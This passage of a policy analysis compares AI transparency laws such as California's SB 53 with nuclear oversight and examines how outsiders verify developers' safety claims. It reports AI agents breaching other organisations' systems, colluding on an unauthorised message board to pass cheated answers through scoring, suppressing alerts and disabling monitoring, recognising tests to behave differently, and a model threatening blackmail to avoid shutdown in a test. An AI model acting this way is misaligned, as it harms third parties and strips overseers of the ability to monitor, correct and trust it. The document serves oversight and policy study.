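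None of these arrangements has much of a record yet. By the beginning of October 2026, SB 53 had been in force for nine months and the Commission's enforcement powers for two. California must publish its first anonymised report on critical incidents in 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029.

### Update intervals and the pace of change

Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted 17 changes of the leading model between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader stayed in the lead for about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead changes about seven times between yearly framework reviews, three or four times between six-monthly model reports in Europe, and nearly twice between quarterly summaries of internal use.

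This comparison makes the laws look slower than they are, because the lead passes between companies, so each developer releases leading models less often than the industry as a whole. All three states also require developers to publish a new transparency report for each new or substantially modified model by the day of its release, however soon it follows the last one. A nuclear licensee, by contrast, may take up to two years to update its safety report.

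The framework is more likely to go out of date. A developer might write its tests for a model that answers questions and still be using them eleven months later for one that works unsupervised for days. SB 53 requires the developer to say what would trigger an early update but lets the developer choose the trigger. California's legal definitions could also go out of date, so the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, including to the threshold of 10^26 operations.

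A reactor lasts long enough for a regulator to reassess it every ten years, but most leading AI models are overtaken within months. Renewing a developer's licence every few years would give a regulator very little information about the models the developer ran in between. The closest equivalent to periodic reapproval is approval before each important release, which is what most people mean when they argue for licensing AI.

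### Should governments approve models before release?

The first argument for relying on reports is speed. HSE requires three months' notice of a material change to an offshore safety case. If an AI regulator took as long, a model that would have been the leading one for seven weeks might be out of date before anyone could use it. This argument is weaker if every developer has to wait, because each release then comes three months later and the order stays the same. But users would still wait longer for useful products, and developers in countries without such a rule could get ahead.

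Expertise is another problem, because none of the agencies chosen to receive the reports has a history of evaluating AI models. California uses its Office of Emergency Services, Illinois uses its emergency management agency, and New York is creating an office within its financial regulator. The NRC employs engineers who can recalculate whether a generator will carry its load. A regulator without equivalent staff would probably either approve everything or delay everything.

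It would also have no agreed standard for approval. An engineer can check whether a generator has a tenth of its capacity to spare, but nobody has settled how reliably a model must refuse to help with a weapon. New York's Governor Hochul complained that the original RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have created a commission to publish standards for assessing AI systems, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law has the state convene working groups to help identify such standards.

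Some opponents think licensing would fail even with a good standard. Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that licensing would concentrate the industry in a few companies, and that governments couldn't enforce it as training became cheaper.

Supporters of licensing have included people who would need a licence themselves. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body that September. By 2025 Altman had changed his mind, and he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

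Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argue more generally in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) that governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models, and to halt it if worrying capabilities appear. Developers would have to show that their plans keep the risks acceptable, so a regulator wouldn't have to prove danger first. Licensing development would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which approval before release would miss.

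The lack of expertise and standards is a serious objection to licensing, but it weakens the reporting laws too. An official who can't tell whether a model is safe enough to approve also can't tell from a summary whether it needs recalling. The Hamaoka reactors needed approval to restart, so they stayed shut while the false data went unnoticed, whereas under the present AI laws a model stays in use while officials assess its risk. That default is reasonable for a model that could at worst do modest harm, but poor for one that might help someone kill thousands of people.

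A state could also require approval only for changes that weaken a developer's published framework, such as dropping a test or raising a threshold, rather than for whole models. The developer would have to wait until a regulator accepted the change, as offshore companies do with material revisions. Frameworks should change less often than models, so a small expert staff might be able to keep up. The regulator would still have to judge whether one week of tests is enough, but the developer would no longer make that decision alone.

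## How far outsiders can verify AI developers' reports

Officials need some way to tell if a developer's claims about a model are true, whether they approve the model before release or only read reports about it. During 2026 the leading developers began letting outsiders see much more, largely because the developers' agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had broken into other organisations' computers. Outsiders can now check some claims fairly well, but for others nobody, including the developer, has a good enough test.

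### Capability, behaviour and compliance

Outsiders need different kinds of access to check a developer's claims about capability, behaviour and compliance. For example, a developer might report that its new model can't carry out a cyberattack without human help (capability), that the model never tried to evade monitoring while the company's staff were using it (behaviour), and that the company ran the two weeks of tests its framework promises (compliance).

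To check the capability claim, a tester needs the software tools and computing power that a determined attacker would have, and access to the model itself, preferably without the safeguards that make it refuse. One success disproves the claim, but a failure is harder to interpret because the tester may have used poor tools or stopped too soon. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. Such tests provide little evidence about a model that can work for hours by itself.

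The behaviour claim is about what the model did when nobody was testing it, so the tester needs records from training and internal use, including alerts from monitoring systems. Saved copies of the model from different stages of training would help her find when an unwanted behaviour began. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, said in October that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

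To check a developer's claim that it complies with its safety framework, an outsider needs test records, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes such a compliance review from an adequacy review, which judges whether the framework and its implementation are good enough. Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews by the time the paper appeared.

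An outsider can assess any of these claims by checking the developer's work or by doing her own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the first kind of assessment confirmatory and distinguishes it from assessments that apply independent methods. A nuclear inspector can likewise read the licensee's log or test a cable with her own meter.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

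### Late discovery and late disclosure in 2026

The incidents of 2026 are a test of self-reporting. The best known is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, concerns this attack.

| Event | When the developer knew | When others learned | Who found or reported it |
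|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | By 20 July | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and OpenAI announced its own part on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agent gains access to an Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | By 10 September | The government on 10 September, the public by 23 September | OpenAI |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests, from April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |

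In the Hugging Face attack, the problem was OpenAI's late discovery. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. It then quickly announced its role. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Neither a heavier penalty for concealment nor a reporting deadline that starts at discovery would have helped, because OpenAI didn't yet know about the attack.

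The delay in the Medicare case is harder to classify as late discovery or late disclosure. The government learned of the access twelve weeks after it happened. If OpenAI's staff discovered it on 1 September, disclosure took nine days and almost all the delay was late discovery. If they discovered it on 30 July, while reviewing their agents' activity, six of the twelve weeks were late disclosure. Only OpenAI's internal records can show which date is correct. Incident reports should therefore give the date of discovery as well as the date of the event, and investigators need a way to check the discovery date. On 4 August, state attorneys general (2026) asked OpenAI to preserve its documents and data about the Hugging Face attack.

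Anthropic announced its three breaches nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the tests involved went back to April, so Anthropic discovered at least some of the breaches very late. OpenAI's announcement may have prompted Anthropic to look for them.

Nobody knows how many incidents there have been. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They allege, largely from press reports, that several of these companies were investigating dozens and eventually thousands of cases in which models acted outside human control. One alleged case is a false report to the Philadelphia police. California's complaint says that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office about more than 80 losses of control during testing. IBTimes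 UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A rising count may also mean that companies are looking harder for incidents.

The companies deserve some credit for these disclosures. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so silence would have been risky. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI has since asked the state to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor models in training or evaluation for serious incidents, which would directly address late discovery.

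Agents can also interfere with monitoring. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). On 22 October, according to METR's *Updates*, METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, found a number of new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring. METR had reported several vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring in March. An emergency generator at a nuclear plant doesn't falsify its own log, though the licensee may. AI agents can hide an incident from the developer, which may then honestly report everything in its records and still leave the incident out.

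California is suing OpenAI under unfair competition and public nuisance law, and no court has yet ruled on the state's claims. OpenAI told the Associated Press that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards.

### Why test results are weak evidence

METR's best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is how long a skilled person would take. In June 2026 METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating.

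To see how scoring can make such a difference, take a simplified example in which a model attempts 100 tasks of the same length, solves 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 40 per cent if the tester counts cheating as failure, 57 per cent if she leaves those tasks out and 70 per cent if she counts cheating as success. The model's horizon is below that task length under the first method and above it under the other two. No method is obviously right. Cheating doesn't show that a model can do the task, but the model may have been able to do it honestly, and some kinds of cheating are themselves a dangerous skill. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and only the lowest of its three horizon estimates is within that limit.

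Tests of behaviour can also mislead because models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of tasks when it does not suspect a test, never misbehaves when it recognises one, and recognises nine tests out of ten. Only 100 of 1,000 tests could then reveal misbehaviour, and there is a 37 per cent chance that none would. In 1,000 real tasks, the same model would misbehave about ten times. Records of real use are therefore often better evidence than tests, though they cover only situations that have already come up.

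Tests can also exaggerate the danger. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute found that many tests for scheming, which check whether a model will secretly work against the people using it, relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. In one well-known test, Anthropic's researchers gave models a fictional user's emails, and Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal his affair if he shut it down. The researchers had repeatedly tried to produce blackmail. Such a test shows that the behaviour is possible, but gives almost no idea how often it would occur in ordinary use.

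Other claims depend on the developer's judgement of its own work. In September Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, and said that its own models had made the ratings. An earlier Anthropic risk report had relied partly on a staff survey to judge how far AI was speeding up research. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and added that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. An outsider with access to a company's code and project records could count what AI agents had completed, but would still have to decide what "leading" the work means.

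Keeping test questions secret from the developer is a partial remedy, since the developer might otherwise train its model on them. AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, has run a pilot in which Google can't see the evaluator's test prompts, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Even with secret prompts, the evaluator still has to decide how to score a model that cheats.

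### Whether GPT-5.3-Codex broke California law

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 was about compliance, which should be the easiest kind of claim to check. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it classified as "high" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow, calls for special safeguards on such models in case they deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

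OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and internal experts indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy and should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and saw no ambiguity.

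The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the allegation remains unproven. An outside group could raise it only because OpenAI had to publish the framework, which counts in the law's favour. But if OpenAI's reading is right, its claim to have complied depends on a claim about what its model can do, and OpenAI acknowledges having no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. An auditor could confirm that the company ran its substitute tests and still not know whether the safeguards were necessary.

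OpenAI also interpreted its own rule in the document that announced the release, whereas the NRC can overrule a nuclear licensee's reading of its tests. OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence, and the ambiguity probably makes a violation harder to prove.

### What outside investigators have found

The most informative outside check so far is the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI had at first allowed only two days, according to Mother Jones. The investigators established that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and worked together for days to get cheated answers past the test's scoring system. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's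 conclusions, except where the report marks it.

The investigators had only six days to examine more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Reading them at one minute each would take nearly 1,200 hours, whereas three people working ten-hour days have 180 hours in six days. The investigators therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) mentions that OpenAI also limited the period in scope to 7 to 13 July. Most of the warning signs from the previous weeks fell outside that period.

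Outside reviews of risk reports take longer and depend more on the developer's own argument. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk, METR received internal documents and written answers, interviewed key employees, and agreed with Anthropic's assessment. About six months later, METR criticized Anthropic's section on risks from automated R&D, which suggests that these reviews are more than a formality. However, the evidence still comes through the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR did not review whether Anthropic was right not to publish it.

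Government institutes have technical staff and don't need a developer's money, but most of their testing depends on the developer's consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that CAISI, the American institute, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI's staff first thought the flaws were harmless but later proved they weren't, so OpenAI evidently needed the check. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), however, reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI, the British institute, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. If an institute only learns of a model at its release, it can't warn anyone about flaws beforehand.

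### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with employee-like access, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October. OpenAI announced its terms on 16 November, and thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes them at length.

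| Evaluator | Subject | Main limits | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto for Anthropic, which can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months | Two reports, from which OpenAI can redact confidential information |
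| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, within which METR sets its own priorities | OpenAI's usual practice is to redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's behaviour tests | Six weeks | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Some findings |

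The six METR employees at Anthropic have by far the best access of any outsiders. They use company hardware and see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see. If they think a redaction hides too much, they can say so publicly without revealing the redacted content. But they have been there for only a few weeks, so there is little evidence yet of how well the arrangement works.

All the OpenAI assessments are narrower than what Altman promised. As thezvi points out, none of the four is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, so the question raised by GPT-5.3-Codex would remain open even if all four went perfectly. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, on the assessors' lack of access to the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied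 that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

Developers choose their evaluators and agree on the scope with them, and publication has been the hardest point to negotiate. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. On 15 October Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings, so public attention may have improved the terms.

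Outside evaluators are funded in different ways. METR's *Featured Research* says that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though AI companies provide access and free use of their models. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, which few other nonprofits in the field could match. Anthropic will pay Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, directly for evaluations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. The Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors is a reason not to assume that such an evaluator is independent. METR has less reason to please a company than a paid auditor does, but it can't do its work if a company withdraws its access.

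Employees could tell evaluators where to look. But if an OpenAI employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to attest. These rules protect trade secrets and prevent evaluators from publishing gossip, but an engineer with a serious concern would have to let OpenAI know that she was talking to Apollo.

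An employee who talks to an outside evaluator might also fear for her job. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) lists whistleblower protection among SB 53's main provisions. The protection covers certain employees who report dangers to the authorities, but a METR evaluator does not count as an authority. Informants led to the successful investigations at TEPCO and Hamaoka, so extending the protection to conversations with embedded evaluators would be an easy improvement.

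### How well the nuclear comparison holds

The American argument for overseeing reactors without a review every ten years depends on inspectors working at the site, licensees reporting events, engineers agreeing on standards and plants changing slowly.

METR's six-person team at Anthropic is comparable to the NRC's resident inspectors, who usually number two at a nuclear site. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic prefers to compare the team with the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Unlike bank examiners and nuclear inspectors, who are there by law and report to agencies that can order changes, METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, and its main power is to publish. Other developers don't have to invite outside evaluators.

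Nuclear event reporting has only a weak counterpart in American AI regulation, because the state AI laws mostly do not cover the minor events from which nuclear regulators learn. California found out about OpenAI's 80 losses of control in connection with an investigation, and no American agency is responsible for drawing lessons from such cases for other developers.

Outsiders mostly lack agreed standards for checking AI developers' reports. Competent engineers who measure a generator's output in kilowatts will get about the same answer, whereas METR alone got three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol. Compliance is a partial exception, because an auditor can establish whether a company ran a promised test if the promise is specific enough.

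AI systems change much faster than nuclear plants. Nuclear inspectors can visit every three years partly because most of the plant will be much the same at the next visit. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest that findings should lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. They also suggest that auditors combine occasional deep reviews of slow-moving matters, such as how a company makes decisions, with automatic monitoring of the models. This approach is closer to an update duty than to a periodic review, but someone other than the developer would do much of the updating.

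AI is easier to inspect than a reactor in one respect. An evaluator can run a saved copy of a model thousands of times, remove its safeguards and provoke it into failing without putting the original at risk, which nobody can do with a reactor vessel. With proper access, outsiders could repeat far more of a developer's tests than NRC inspectors could repeat of a licensee's.

People who favour reporting can reasonably reply to these criticisms that reapproval would meet the same limits. Suppose a law required a regulator's approval for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would need approval on two of METR's figures but not on the third. If it did, the regulator would have to rely on the same doubtful tests as everyone else, and the model might recognise that the regulator was testing it too. Approval before release would also not have prevented the Hugging Face attack,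 because OpenAI's agents carried it out while running on experimental models inside the company.

The reply is right about measurement but leaves out access. A developer that needs approval has to hand over the records an official asks for, whereas METR and Apollo had to negotiate for access. A legal right of access, such as the European Commission now has, could provide much the same access without reapproval. Reapproval also changes who interprets an unclear result. When tests could not establish how autonomous GPT-5.3-Codex was, OpenAI relied on its own judgement and released the model. Under reapproval, a regulator would have made that decision.
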